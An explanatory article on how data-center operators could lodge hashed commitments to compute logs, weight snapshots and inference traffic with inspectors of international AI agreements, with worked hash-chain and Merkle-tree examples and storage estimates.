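# Cryptographic commitments to data-center compute logs lodged with inspectors between visits

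## What it means to commit to a compute log

A cryptographic commitment to a compute log is a short number computed from a data center's records of its activity. The data center's operator gives this number to an outside inspector but keeps the records secret. When the operator later reveals the records, the inspector repeats the computation and compares the result with the original number. If even one character of the records has changed, the two numbers will not match. Researchers have proposed using such commitments to verify international agreements on artificial intelligence, in which states might promise, for example, not to train models beyond a certain size.

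Inspectors do not see what a data center's machines do between visits. Suppose an agreement provides for an inspection every 90 days. The inspector (technical papers say "verifier"), who may work for a rival state or an international agency, arrives on day 90 and asks what the machines have been doing since the last visit. The operator (the "prover") hands over the logs, which may be accurate or may have been edited the day before. Examining the hardware helps little, because chips that served customers on day 31 look the same on day 90 as chips that trained a forbidden model. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) therefore thought it likely that inspections of data centers will detect unauthorized training only if the chips keep logs of their activity.

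A compute log lists what each processor did and when. The relevant processors here are accelerators, the specialized chips on which developers train and run AI models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their computing power, and describes what such a log might contain. Each entry would give the chip-hours a job used, the type of chip, the time window and the user, along with the model or the code and data involved. One invented entry records 96,000 chip-hours for a named employee's research job and lists the training script and the dataset.

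Records like these are easily lost or altered. Logging software commonly overwrites old entries to save space, and administrators delete what they no longer need. The underlying evidence disappears even sooner. Shavit (2023) explains in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that an accelerator in a training run holds part of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in its memory, and that each training step replaces them. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, contrasted the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to tamper without leaving traces, with digital files, which can be changed without leaving any trace on the medium that stores them. In a data center, the people with permission to edit the log also work for the party that it might incriminate.

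### Hashes, binding and hiding

A cryptographic hash function makes later edits detectable. It turns data of any length into a value of fixed length, called the hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different pieces of data with the same hash. SHA-256, a widely used standard, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits.

Suppose a record consists of a single digit, `0` if an accelerator sat idle during a given minute or `1` if it was training a model. The SHA-256 hash of `0` begins `5feceb66`, and the hash of `1` begins `6b86b273`. An operator that has given the inspector the hash of `1` cannot later present the record as `0`, because the inspector would hash the `0` and get a value that doesn't match. Changing one digit in a thousand-page record would also produce a hash that doesn't match.

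Cryptographers call this property *binding*, meaning that whoever makes a commitment can open it only to the data that went into it. Because the operator writes the records, it could try to cheat by preparing two that share a hash, one true and one false but innocent-looking, then lodging that hash and choosing later which record to show. For a 256-bit hash, the best general method of finding such a pair takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, which is infeasible. Haber and Stornetta saw that time-stamping particularly needs protection against this kind of preparation. A person who signs a document has an interest in following the signature scheme's instructions, but a dishonest user of time-stamps may gain by breaking the time-stamping scheme's rules, for instance by picking a hash function for which matching pairs are easy to find. An agreement should therefore specify the hash function rather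 than let the operator choose it.

A commitment stays binding only while its hash function remains secure. Haber and Stornetta cited Ronald Rivest's MD4 as a practical example of such a function, but cryptographers had broken it by the mid-1990s. A broken function casts doubt on every earlier time-stamp that relied on it. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposed stamping each document again, together with its old certificate, under a better function before the old one fails. It also corrected a mistake in the 1991 paper, which had proposed renewing the certificate alone. Renewal hardly matters over 90 days, but it would matter for an agreement that lets inspectors reopen records from years back.

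The other property is *hiding*: the inspector who holds the commitment cannot work out the data behind it. Haber and Stornetta treated hashing as enough to solve the privacy problem. That is more or less true for a long, unpredictable document, but compute records are short and formulaic. An inspector who holds `5feceb66` and knows that the record must be `0` or `1` can hash both and see which one matches. The same method would work on a more realistic record, with a chip number, a minute and one of a few dozen job types, but would take slightly longer.

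The standard repair is for the operator to draw a long random number *r* for each record *m*, keep it secret, and hash the two together:

*c* = H(*r*, *m*)

The inspector receives only *c*. Guessing *m* no longer helps, because the inspector would also have to guess the 256 random bits of *r*, which is infeasible. To open the commitment, the operator reveals *r* and *m*, and the inspector checks that they hash to *c*. The commitment is still binding, because a false opening would require two different inputs with the same hash.

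A commitment to the log is a 32-byte hash, which is too short to contain millions of records. Unlike an encrypted copy, it cannot be turned back into the records with a key. If the operator loses the records, nobody can open the commitment that the inspector holds.

### The cycle in five steps

The running example is a data center that has 100,000 accelerators and writes one record per accelerator per minute. The operator lodges one commitment an hour, and an inspector visits every 90 days.

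1. **Record.** Each minute the logging system writes 100,000 records, which makes six million an hour.
2. **Hash.** At the end of the hour the operator reduces the six million records to a single value, by means of a chain or tree of hashes.
3. **Lodge.** The operator sends that value to the inspector, who notes when it arrived. In 90 days the inspector collects 2,160 values. At 32 bytes each they come to about 69 kilobytes, less than an ordinary photograph.
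4. **Keep the plaintext.** The operator stores the readable records and their random numbers on its own premises. By the day of the visit there are 12.96 billion records.
5. **Open on demand.** The inspector names certain records or hours, the operator produces them, and the inspector recomputes the hashes and compares them with the lodged values.

The most detailed recent design follows this pattern. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya has the verifier receive only signed hashes while the prover keeps the plaintext. The verifier can later challenge a random subset, which the prover must then feed into a secure evaluation environment on site, so confidential data never leaves the facility, even in encrypted form. If the challenged data is missing or does not match its hash,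 the prover fails outright. This rule makes step 4 an obligation, because otherwise an operator could evade any challenge by reporting a disk failure.

Commitments help the inspector mainly by limiting how long the operator has to rewrite a record. Without them, the operator has up to 90 days to rewrite the record of a given minute. Hourly lodging reduces that to at most an hour, and to almost no time for a record written just before the hour. Bayer and colleagues explain the underlying principle in terms of causality, since a hash can be computed only after the document exists. A hash that reached the inspector at three o'clock on day 31 therefore shows that the matching records existed by then.

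### Unchanged, true and complete

A matching hash shows that nobody changed the log after the operator lodged it. An inspector would also like to know that the log was true when lodged and that it is complete, but a commitment alone doesn't establish either.

Suppose that one accelerator spends a minute of day 31 on a forbidden training run. If the operator records the minute as training, lodges the hour's commitment, and on day 80 thinks better of it and alters the entry to idle, the opened record will fail to match. The commitment has done its work. But the operator might have written "idle" in the first place. The false record then goes into the hash like any other, and on day 90 it matches perfectly. Or the operator might run the job on a further 5,000 accelerators that it never declared. No record mentions them, and every hash still matches. (A gap among the *declared* accelerators would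 be easier to spot, since the inspector knows that each hour should hold six million records.)

Haber and Stornetta wrote that if time can pass between a document's creation and its stamping, a time-stamp is in general only "evidence that a document has not been back-dated." They saw a wider use for documents they called tamper-unpredictable. Their example was a company that handles many documents a day, a few of which later turn out to be incriminating. If the company stamps every document on creation, it will be too late to doctor the incriminating ones by the time it discovers which they are.

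That argument works against an operator that comes to regret an honest log, but not against one that plans a violation in advance and so knows from the start which records it needs to falsify. Lodging commitments still makes the lie harder to sustain, because the operator has to settle on its false account hour by hour, before it knows which records the inspector will pick or what an employee might later disclose. Cankaya adds that inspectors can reanalyze old records with newer software, so a cheat would have to anticipate methods of analysis that do not yet exist.

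Evidence that the records are true has to come from outside the commitment, chiefly from rerunning some of the recorded computations to check whether they give the recorded results. Showing that the records are complete is even harder, and much depends on it. The framework in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for example, seeks to establish compliance by accounting for all large-scale use of AI computing power, but matching hashes cannot show that no such use was left out of the log.

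### Origins and present state

The idea predates its proposed use for compute logs. Haber and Stornetta developed it at Bellcore, a telecommunications research company, with patents and business records in mind. They first considered a service that keeps a dated copy of every document, which they called a digital safety-deposit box. This exposes the documents to the service, requires a great deal of storage, and leaves the client dependent on the service's competence and honesty. Sending hashes instead of documents addresses privacy and storage. To guard against dishonesty, they proposed linking, in which each certificate includes information from the one before, so that the service cannot backdate a new document without conflicting with certificates that other clients already hold. They also suggested that a company could hash each day's documents into a log and submit only the log for stamping,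 which is nearly the same as the scheme described above.

In *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*, Just showed that a user of the linking scheme could still back-date a stamp by colluding with the time-stamping service. In an AI agreement, the inspector fills the role of that service and would normally have strong reasons not to collude with the operator. The attack is therefore less worrying here, though an agreement with many parties could not safely assume that every inspector is independent. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing a daily summary hash in newspapers, which libraries would preserve. Surety has used these ideas commercially since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes photographs from 2018 of Haber holding a copy of the New York Times with the current hash circled.

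In 2023 Shavit proposed using commitments in AI agreements. In his proposal, an accelerator's firmware, its built-in control software, copies the model weights from memory at random moments and hashes the copy. The operator keeps the weights, and the hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the inspector trusts. The inspector can later demand the weights that match the hash and an account of the training that produced them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, combined a registry of chip activity with re-running small segments of the declared work. It rated the feasibility of the re-running as medium and judged it one to five years away. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) listed four routes to verification, including audit trails that are difficult to falsify, "possibly using cryptographic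 techniques". In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues moved the hashing from the chips to devices that copy the traffic on a data center's cables. They estimated that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

All of these remain designs. As of December 2026, no state or company had publicly reported lodging commitments to a data center's compute logs under an AI agreement. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 calls for outside auditors, but it is voluntary and leaves open what the auditors must test, according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

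The closest thing to working code covers single replies from a model, which is much narrower than the activity of a whole data center. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a scheme for auditing commercial AI services, the provider publishes a hash of its model and commits to some intermediate values for each query. An auditor, posing as an ordinary customer, then demands proof for a few queries chosen at random. The logging takes about one kilobyte per token (a word or part of a word), which *IMMACULATE* describes as negligible.

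FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic and industry collaborators, goes further and proves cryptographically that a particular model produced a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), committing to the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model is a one-time step that takes about 39 minutes and produces a 6.5-megabyte file. Committing therefore already takes little compute, but generating the proofs has an overhead of about 72 times per chip compared with ordinary operation.

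Interest in the field has grown. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how third parties can obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. But David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in his 1 December survey, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. In his view, states that agreed now to halt training would probably have to close their data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check compliance.

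## Choosing what to record and how long to keep it

Inspectors can use a log to check compliance with a rule only if it records the relevant information. If an agreement caps the computing power a country uses for training, inspectors need to know how many chip-hours went to training, but not what customers typed. If it forbids particular uses of a model, they need to see some of what customers typed. Negotiators have to settle the level of detail in advance, because opening a commitment reveals only what the operator recorded at the time.

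Recording more detail also exposes more secrets. *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks essay on arms control, describes the 1963 test-ban talks, in which the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Inspections provided assurance but also opportunities for espionage, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only category that needed on-site inspections. The essay predicts the same conflict over AI and adds that better AI analysis would worsen it, since the same software can detect violations and infer secrets.

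Published proposals rely on four kinds of record, from one entry per job down to the inputs and outputs of each forward pass. (A forward pass is one run of data through a model. A chatbot typically makes one for each token of its reply.)

| Record | Total compute | Training or inference | Which model | Which use | Secrets exposed if opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job accounts | Yes, as declared | As declared | As declared | Broad categories | Research priorities, staff, large customers |
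| Activity of each accelerator | Yes, chip by chip | Probably | No | No | Spare capacity, failures, size of jobs |
| Hashes of model weights | For each training run | Yes, with a training transcript | Yes | No | Weights, training data, settings |
| Inputs and outputs | Yes, by adding up re-run work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Customers' conversations, plus the weights needed to re-run them |

### Accounts of each job

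Dean and Larsen want every AI company to keep a database that accounts for all the GPU-hours it uses (a GPU is the most common kind of accelerator). Each entry gives the type of chip and the time window, along with details that depend on the work. For research and development, the entry names the job's owner, code and datasets, and links to any AI agent that launched the job and any jobs or agents that the job launched. For inference, which means running a trained model, the entry gives the requesting account, the model, the number of tokens and the transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids the company to retain data, in which case the transcript is omitted. Entries for outside customers record whether the conversations are later used for training. Entries for monitoring jobs, in which a model checks other traffic for misuse, link to the monitored jobs.

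The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100, and estimates how much capacity stood idle. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work is anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the resulting shares of compute, its method, an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those it counted as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure. In one hypothetical example, capabilities research takes 64% of the compute, serving customers takes 19%, and 7% is idle.

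The purpose is to slow AI development. Once auditors can verify the shares, companies could cap the share of compute used for capabilities work, and Dean and Larsen consider a cap of 15%. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, needs such accounts. Without them, a company could evade almost any restriction by doing the prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors.

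Dean and Larsen describe several ways the accounts could mislead. Executives could lie, or employees could conspire without the leadership's knowledge. A company could also drift into gaming the measure without explicit deception, for example by using outside compute or by classifying capabilities work as something else. They acknowledge that capabilities work is hard to define precisely. They conclude that the baseline method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under heavy pressure to cheat. They argue that auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure if they took additional measures.

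Hourly commitments to the database would stop a company from moving a job to another category after learning which projects the auditor had drawn, but the company could still misclassify the job at the start.

Whether 6% is good enough depends on the rule. If the rule limits capabilities work to a share of all compute, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%, which is a large overshoot but still far below the 64% in the example. The 6% matters much more if the rule limits the size of any single training run. Under the "compute accounting" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, once inspectors have verified the registry of chip activity, the operator has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. The running example's 100,000 accelerators supply 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and 6% of that is about 13 million. At the full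 speed of an H100, about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, those hours could support a training run of 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about 150 times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Real training runs are slower, but even at a third of that speed the unexplained hours would supply about 50 times GPT-3's training compute.

### Records of each accelerator

The running example uses a finer log, with one record per accelerator per minute. A research job of 96,000 chip-hours, which takes one line in a job account, becomes 5.76 million records. An inspector can check the job accounts by adding up these records. Every chip-minute attributed to a job must appear in the chip records, and none may be counted twice.

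Besides a label, a record can contain measurements such as power draw, memory use, clock speed and temperature. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a language model judged from such measurements whether a job was training or inference and how large the job's model was. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, however, considers classification from measurements like power consumption difficult when the operator is a state trying to deceive the inspectors, though more feasible if the inspectors get temporary access to the code and so to correctly labeled examples. In any case, inspectors cannot tell from a power reading whether a permitted model was writing advertisements or planning a cyberattack.

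### Snapshots of the weights

In Shavit's design, accelerators hash the model weights in their own memory, and the hashes identify the model. Large models do not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a shard of the weights, a list of millions or billions of numbers. The firmware briefly pauses the chip to copy and hash its shard. It must do this at random times, because on a fixed schedule the operator could swap in innocuous weights just beforehand.

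Shavit's calculations use an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. In the running example, that produces about 900,000 hashes between visits, or 29 megabytes. This rate will miss most small jobs but is enough to detect large ones. A single chip that trains a model for one day has roughly a 10% chance of leaving a snapshot, while 1,000 chips training for a day would leave about 100.

On its own a shard is useless to the inspector, who knows neither the rest of the model nor how the developer trained it. It becomes evidence because nobody is likely to arrive at the same numbers in another way. Even with each number rounded to a single bit, a shard has far more than 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible values, and the one on the chip is the nearly deterministic result of a particular training run. Shavit therefore requires the developer to keep a *training transcript*:

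*T* = {*M*, *D*, *W*}

*M* is the metadata needed to repeat the run, including the developer's settings (hyperparameters), the random seed and the loss function that training tries to minimize. *D* is the training data in the order in which the model saw it. *W* is a series of checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at successive points in the run. For each snapshot on a chip the inspector examines, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to that snapshot's shard.

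Inspectors can use an authentic transcript of a training run to work out how much compute the run used, whether the data included code for exploiting security flaws, and what fraction of the steps used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. They can also test the finished model's abilities. Shavit has the developer report only hashes of the transcript at first, to protect its secrets. The plaintext later goes into a "trusted cluster", a set of chips with no outside connection that both sides trust, where parts of the training are re-run to test whether the transcript is genuine.

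The developer might forge a transcript that shows permitted training producing the right shard. Shavit leaves open the problem of finding an efficient test that provably detects forgeries. Earlier research on "proof of learning" dealt with outsiders who falsely claim to have trained a model. A treaty violator is a harder opponent, because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than it used on the original run.

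Rules about what to record can make forgery harder. One is to require every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produced from a short seed. Otherwise a developer could present one long forbidden run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit also suggests that the developer commit to its settings and training data before the run begins. No snapshot exists at that point, so the developer cannot devise false data to fit one. This is difficult to apply to online reinforcement learning, which generates training data during the run, and developers rely on reinforcement learning much more now than they did in 2023.

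How often chips should take snapshots depends on how many chips the inspector is willing to examine. For a fleet of *C* chips, each performing *a* operations a day, and visits every *T* days, Shavit's formula reduces to

*s* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*), where *q* = (*H* / *aTC*) × (1 − e<sup>−*fT*</sup>)

Here *s* is the number of chips to examine per visit, *p* the desired chance of detection, *H* the permitted size of a training run, and *f* the number of snapshots per chip per day. The fraction *H* / *aTC* is the smallest share of the fleet that could perform *H* operations between visits. The last bracket is the probability that a given chip takes at least one snapshot in that time. Snapshots taken before the run reaches the limit are not evidence of a violation, so the guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit.

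Suppose the limit is 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the running example's accelerators are H100s. An inspector who wants a 90% chance of detection must examine 178 of the 100,000 chips at each visit. If the chips took snapshots only once every 100 days, the number would rise to 301. Taking snapshots more often than every ten days would hardly reduce the number, because at that rate nearly every chip already takes at least one in 90 days.

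The design has problems that more snapshots would not solve. The firmware has to find the weights in memory, where the layout varies between programs. Accelerators also run other heavy computations, such as climate models, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish these from AI training. Some chips would therefore need exemptions, and the guarantee would cover only the rest. The weights also don't show what a model is used for, because they stay the same whatever users ask it to do.

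### Inputs and outputs

Cankaya argues that totals, such as a model's training compute or the ratio of training to inference, reveal too little to enforce the rules that states may want. Those rules could include a list of approved models and a list of forbidden uses, such as covert influence campaigns. He thinks the hardest violation to detect is the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose. A system that could detect this could also detect unapproved models and covert training, so he asks for evidence that identifies every forward pass, chiefly its input and output tokens. He invites readers to tell him if this is "trying too much".

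To re-run a forward pass exactly, an inspector needs the tokens and, according to Cankaya, the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the operator split the model across chips, the software versions and the batch size (the number of requests the chips processed together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference, and recording it takes a single integer.

These records are the most sensitive of the four kinds because they include customers' private conversations. In Cankaya's design, the inspector sees only a verdict in an agreed format, but the operator still has to keep the conversations. This conflicts with the no-retention contracts that Dean and Larsen accommodate. An agreement at this level of detail would have to override such contracts or leave the traffic they cover unverifiable.

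### The manifest

The inspector also needs to know which hashes belong to which computation. In Cankaya's design the hashes come from network taps, devices that copy the traffic on the data center's cables. A tap hashes groups of packets without interpreting them, so one hash may cover the end of a chatbot's reply and the start of a file download. The operator therefore writes a *manifest*, a list that matches the hashes to the computations.

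In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token. One prompt produces a reply of 120 tokens and the next a reply of 70, so the first hash covers all of the first reply and 30 tokens of the second, and the second hash covers the remaining 40. If the inspector challenges the first hash, the operator learns from the manifest that it must produce both prompts, both replies and the exact point at which to cut the second reply. Without that information, the operator could hold all the right data and still fail to reproduce the hash.

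Cankaya describes a private manifest and an optional public one. The operator keeps the private manifest, which can include the tokens themselves. The public manifest gives the inspector only broad labels, such as "reply to a prompt" for one range of hashes and "file download" for the next. The inspector can then choose what kind of activity to challenge. Without labels, the inspector would have to challenge stretches of traffic long enough to contain whole files.

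The inspector can check whether a label is right by opening the data behind its hash. But if the operator could write its manifest just before a visit, it could adapt the manifest to what it had learned since lodging the traffic hashes. It should therefore lodge a hash of the manifest together with the hashes of the traffic.

### Keeping the plaintext

An honest operator that loses a record cannot clear itself, because the hash alone cannot prove that the lost data showed no wrongdoing. Cankaya's rule that missing data count as an outright failure treats this operator the same as one that destroyed evidence.

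Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of an operator's records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of exposing at least one. An honest operator that has lost 0.1% of its records is just as likely to fail the inspection, so it needs backup copies.

The operator also has to keep the exact bytes. If a database upgrade changed the date format, every record would still be readable but would no longer match its hash. The operator must also keep the secret random number it hashed with each record and, where a tap hashes encrypted traffic, the encryption keys. Cankaya would let the operator regenerate data instead of storing it, provided the result is bit-for-bit identical. Ordinary networking software does not guarantee this, because it can divide the same data into packets differently each time.

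The agreement has to specify how long these duties last. In the running example, the minimum is 90 days, and the operator would need to keep records longer if inspectors may re-examine them with better software. Existing rules on network traffic require much less. Cankaya notes that a US government memorandum required civilian agencies to keep full copies of their network traffic for 72 hours, and only at the highest of its four logging levels. In May 2026 the government replaced the memorandum with a more flexible, risk-based policy.

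Records that must remain convincing for years also depend on their digital signatures. According to the newsletter *AI #197*, US agencies and several large technology companies have urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which aims to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Such computers would threaten today's common signature schemes far more than they would threaten hashes such as SHA-256. An operator that must keep records for years should therefore expect to have its old commitments signed again under a newer scheme.

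### How much storage it takes

The minute-by-minute log is small. A 200-byte record has room for a chip number, a time, a job label and a few measurements. At that size, the 12.96 billion records from 90 days take up about 2.6 terabytes, and a 32-byte random number for each record adds 0.4 terabytes. A single 28-terabyte hard disk, which Cankaya and colleagues price at about €500, could hold nine copies.

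Weight snapshots need far more space. A shard of a billion 16-bit numbers takes up two gigabytes, so the 900,000 snapshots would fill 1.8 petabytes (1,800 terabytes). Training transcripts would add to that, and Shavit notes that each checkpoint may take up terabytes. Developers would have to keep transcripts for small training runs as well as large ones, because without a transcript an inspector cannot tell which kind of run a shard came from.

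Inputs and outputs take up the most space. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data center with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second. They assume that every token travels to the customer in its own message of about 200 bytes, most of which is formatting, and that a tap hashes each message separately. That makes 6.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> messages a year:

- Hashes, kept by the inspector: 6.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 32 bytes ≈ 200 petabytes
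- Plaintext, kept by the operator: 6.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 200 bytes ≈ 1,260 petabytes

The plaintext would fill 45,000 disks costing about €22.5 million, estimated at less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. That price covers only the disks, not backup copies or the servers to run them. Customers' prompts would add little, because their tokens do not arrive one at a time, each in its own wrapper. An operator that had to keep only 90 days of traffic would need about 311 petabytes, or €5.6 million worth of disks.

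Cankaya and colleagues call these figures a pessimistic upper bound. They assume that every GPU serves customers at full speed all year and that nobody compresses the data. A network packet can carry 1,500 bytes, so several of the 200-byte messages would fit into one. The operator could also store only the tokens and rebuild the formatting when challenged, as long as it can reproduce each message exactly. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token takes three bytes, which would cut the year's plaintext from 1,260 petabytes to about 19.

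Hashing packets in groups of 150 reduces the data the inspector holds from 200 petabytes to 1.3. Grouping also makes messages harder to guess from their hashes, since a single token has only 200,000 possible values. But larger groups make each challenge take more computation. Cankaya and colleagues point out that a single hash for a whole month's traffic would take almost no space, but checking it would mean recomputing the entire month. Larger groups also make data loss worse, since one missing packet makes it impossible to verify the other 149 under the same hash.

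## Hashing the records so that later changes show

In the running example, the operator reduces each hour's six million records to a single 32-byte value. If it hashed them as one long file, it would have to hand over the whole file to open one record. Log designers avoid this by hashing each record separately and combining the hashes in a chain or a tree.

The operator first hashes each record together with its secret random number, then puts this record hash into the chain or tree in place of the record. Opening one record often means showing the inspector the hashes of its neighbors, and the random numbers help keep the contents of those neighbors secret.

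### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the operator hashes each new record together with the previous hash:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = H(*h*<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ *record*<sub>i</sub>)

The sign ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first step has no previous hash, so it uses an agreed starting value such as zero.

SHA-256 is too laborious to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 37 and the record by 11, adds the two results, and keeps the last two digits. The example also leaves out the random numbers. Suppose an accelerator serves customers for two minutes, trains a model for one minute and then sits idle for one. In the log, 2 means serving customers, 1 means training and 0 means idle.

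| Minute | Record | Calculation | Hash | Hash if minute 3 becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 37 × 0 + 11 × 2 = 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | 2 | 37 × 22 + 11 × 2 = 836 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 1 | 37 × 36 + 11 × 1 = 1,343 | 43 | 32 |
| 4 | 0 | 37 × 43 + 11 × 0 = 1,591 | 91 | 84 |

The operator lodges the final hash, 91, with the inspector and later changes the record for minute 3 from training to idle. If it leaves the stored hashes alone, the chain breaks at minute 3, where the recalculated hash is 32 but the stored hash is 43. If it also recalculates the stored hashes, they match the altered records, but the final hash is 84 instead of the 91 the inspector holds. Swapping the records for minutes 2 and 3 would also be detected, because the final hash would then be 39.

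The toy function is easy to defeat. After changing minute 3, the operator could write 37 as the record for minute 4, and the chain would end in 91 again (37 × 32 + 11 × 37 = 1,591). With SHA-256, finding a record that brings the chain back to the lodged value would take about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts.

Because each hash depends on the one before, the latest hash fixes the whole log up to that point. Maniatis and Baker, in *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists*, treat such a value as a commitment to both the contents and the order of the sequence. An inspector with only the last lodged value can therefore detect a change to any record it covers. The earlier values help to date the records and locate a change. The inspector can restart the calculation from each lodged value, so a mismatch narrows the change to a particular hour.

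A chain's weakness is that checking one record takes a lot of work. To check minute 3 against the lodged value, 91, the inspector needs the hash before it, the record itself and every later record. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach considered a log of 80 million events. To check one randomly chosen event in a hash chain, an auditor would need 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes, while the same check took about 3 kilobytes with their tree.

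In the running example, the inspector holds a value for the end of each hour, so a check can stop there. Verifying one record still takes three million record hashes on average, or 96 megabytes. An inspector with thousands of records to verify would do better to take the record hashes for all 90 days, which come to 415 gigabytes and would fit on one disk. A chain is clumsy but workable for a log with one record per accelerator per minute. It would not work for a log of inputs and outputs, whose hashes could fill 200 petabytes a year.

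Maniatis and Baker tried to shorten the check by adding links that skip over many records at once. Every second record also includes the hash from two places back, every fourth record the hash from four places back, and so on. Crosby and Wallach objected that this creates several routes between the same two records, and that a dishonest operator could make the routes disagree. An auditor new to the log would have to receive every record to rule this out.

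### Merkle trees

To build a Merkle tree, the operator hashes the record hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value, the root, remains. Each record has only one route to the root. The tree below uses the toy function again, multiplying the left-hand number by 37 and the right-hand number by 11. The bottom row of numbers shows the hashes of eight records, R1 to R8.

```
                    18
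             /              \
           25                63
         /    \            /    \
       56      23        70      43
      /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
    14   58  36   81  27   61  45   98
    R1   R2  R3   R4  R5   R6  R7   R8
```

The operator lodges the root, 18. At the visit, the inspector asks for R6. The operator reveals the record and its random number, from which the inspector calculates the record hash, 61. The operator also supplies an *inclusion proof*, the hashes the inspector needs to calculate the root from 61, which here are 27, 43 and 25.

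1. 27 and 61 give 37 × 27 + 11 × 61 = 1,670, so the hash is 70.
2. 70 and 43 give 37 × 70 + 11 × 43 = 3,063, so the hash is 63.
3. 25 and 63 give 37 × 25 + 11 × 63 = 1,618, so the hash is 18.

The result matches the lodged root. If the operator had altered R6 so that its hash was 68, the same steps would give 47, 12 and finally 57. The inspector needed only three hashes for this check and saw none of the other seven records. Doubling the number of records adds only one more hash to the proof.

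The proof also shows the record's position. The inspector puts 61 on the right in the first step because R6 is the right-hand record in its pair. An operator that tried to pass off R6 as R5 would have to put 61 on the left, and the pair would hash to 54 instead of 70.

This works in the running example because every hour has exactly six million places to fill. If the agreement numbers the minutes from 0 to 59 and the accelerators from 0 to 99,999, the record for accelerator *c* in minute *t* can go in place 100,000*t* + *c*. An inspector who wants the record for accelerator 4,711 in minute 31 asks for place 3,104,711, and the operator cannot substitute a more innocent-looking record from another place. *Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) uses a similar idea for smart devices, where each entry's timestamp determines its place in an hourly tree and unused places hold a standard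 empty value.

The agreement needs to specify a few details of the tree, and it could copy them from the specification for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, requires a 0 byte in front of a record before it is hashed and a 1 byte in front of a pair of hashes. Without these prefixes, if the pair of hashes 27 and 61 hashed to 70, the operator could pass the pair off as a single record reading "27, 61".

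The hashing rules also cover logs whose length is not a power of two. The left branch takes the largest power of two smaller than the total, and the right branch takes the rest. For six million records, the left branch gets 4,194,304 and the right gets 1,805,696. The same rule then divides each branch. Because the number of records determines the tree's shape, the operator should lodge that number with the root.

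Some rules for filling an incomplete hash tree can give different logs the same root. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), which describes a logging system for AI agents, repeats the last record hash to fill the tree. A log of three records then has the same root as a log of four in which the last record duplicates the third. The system's records carry sequence numbers, which would expose the duplicate, but an agreement could avoid the ambiguity by choosing another rule.

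### Proving that a log has only grown

If the operator builds a separate tree for each hour, the inspector receives 2,160 unconnected roots over 90 days. Alternatively, the operator can keep one tree for the whole period and add each hour's records on the right, so that every lodged root covers all the records since the last visit. The inspector then needs to know that each new tree contains the previous one unchanged. Crosby and Wallach designed their version of the Merkle tree, the *history tree*, so that an operator can prove this efficiently, using what is now usually called a *consistency proof*.

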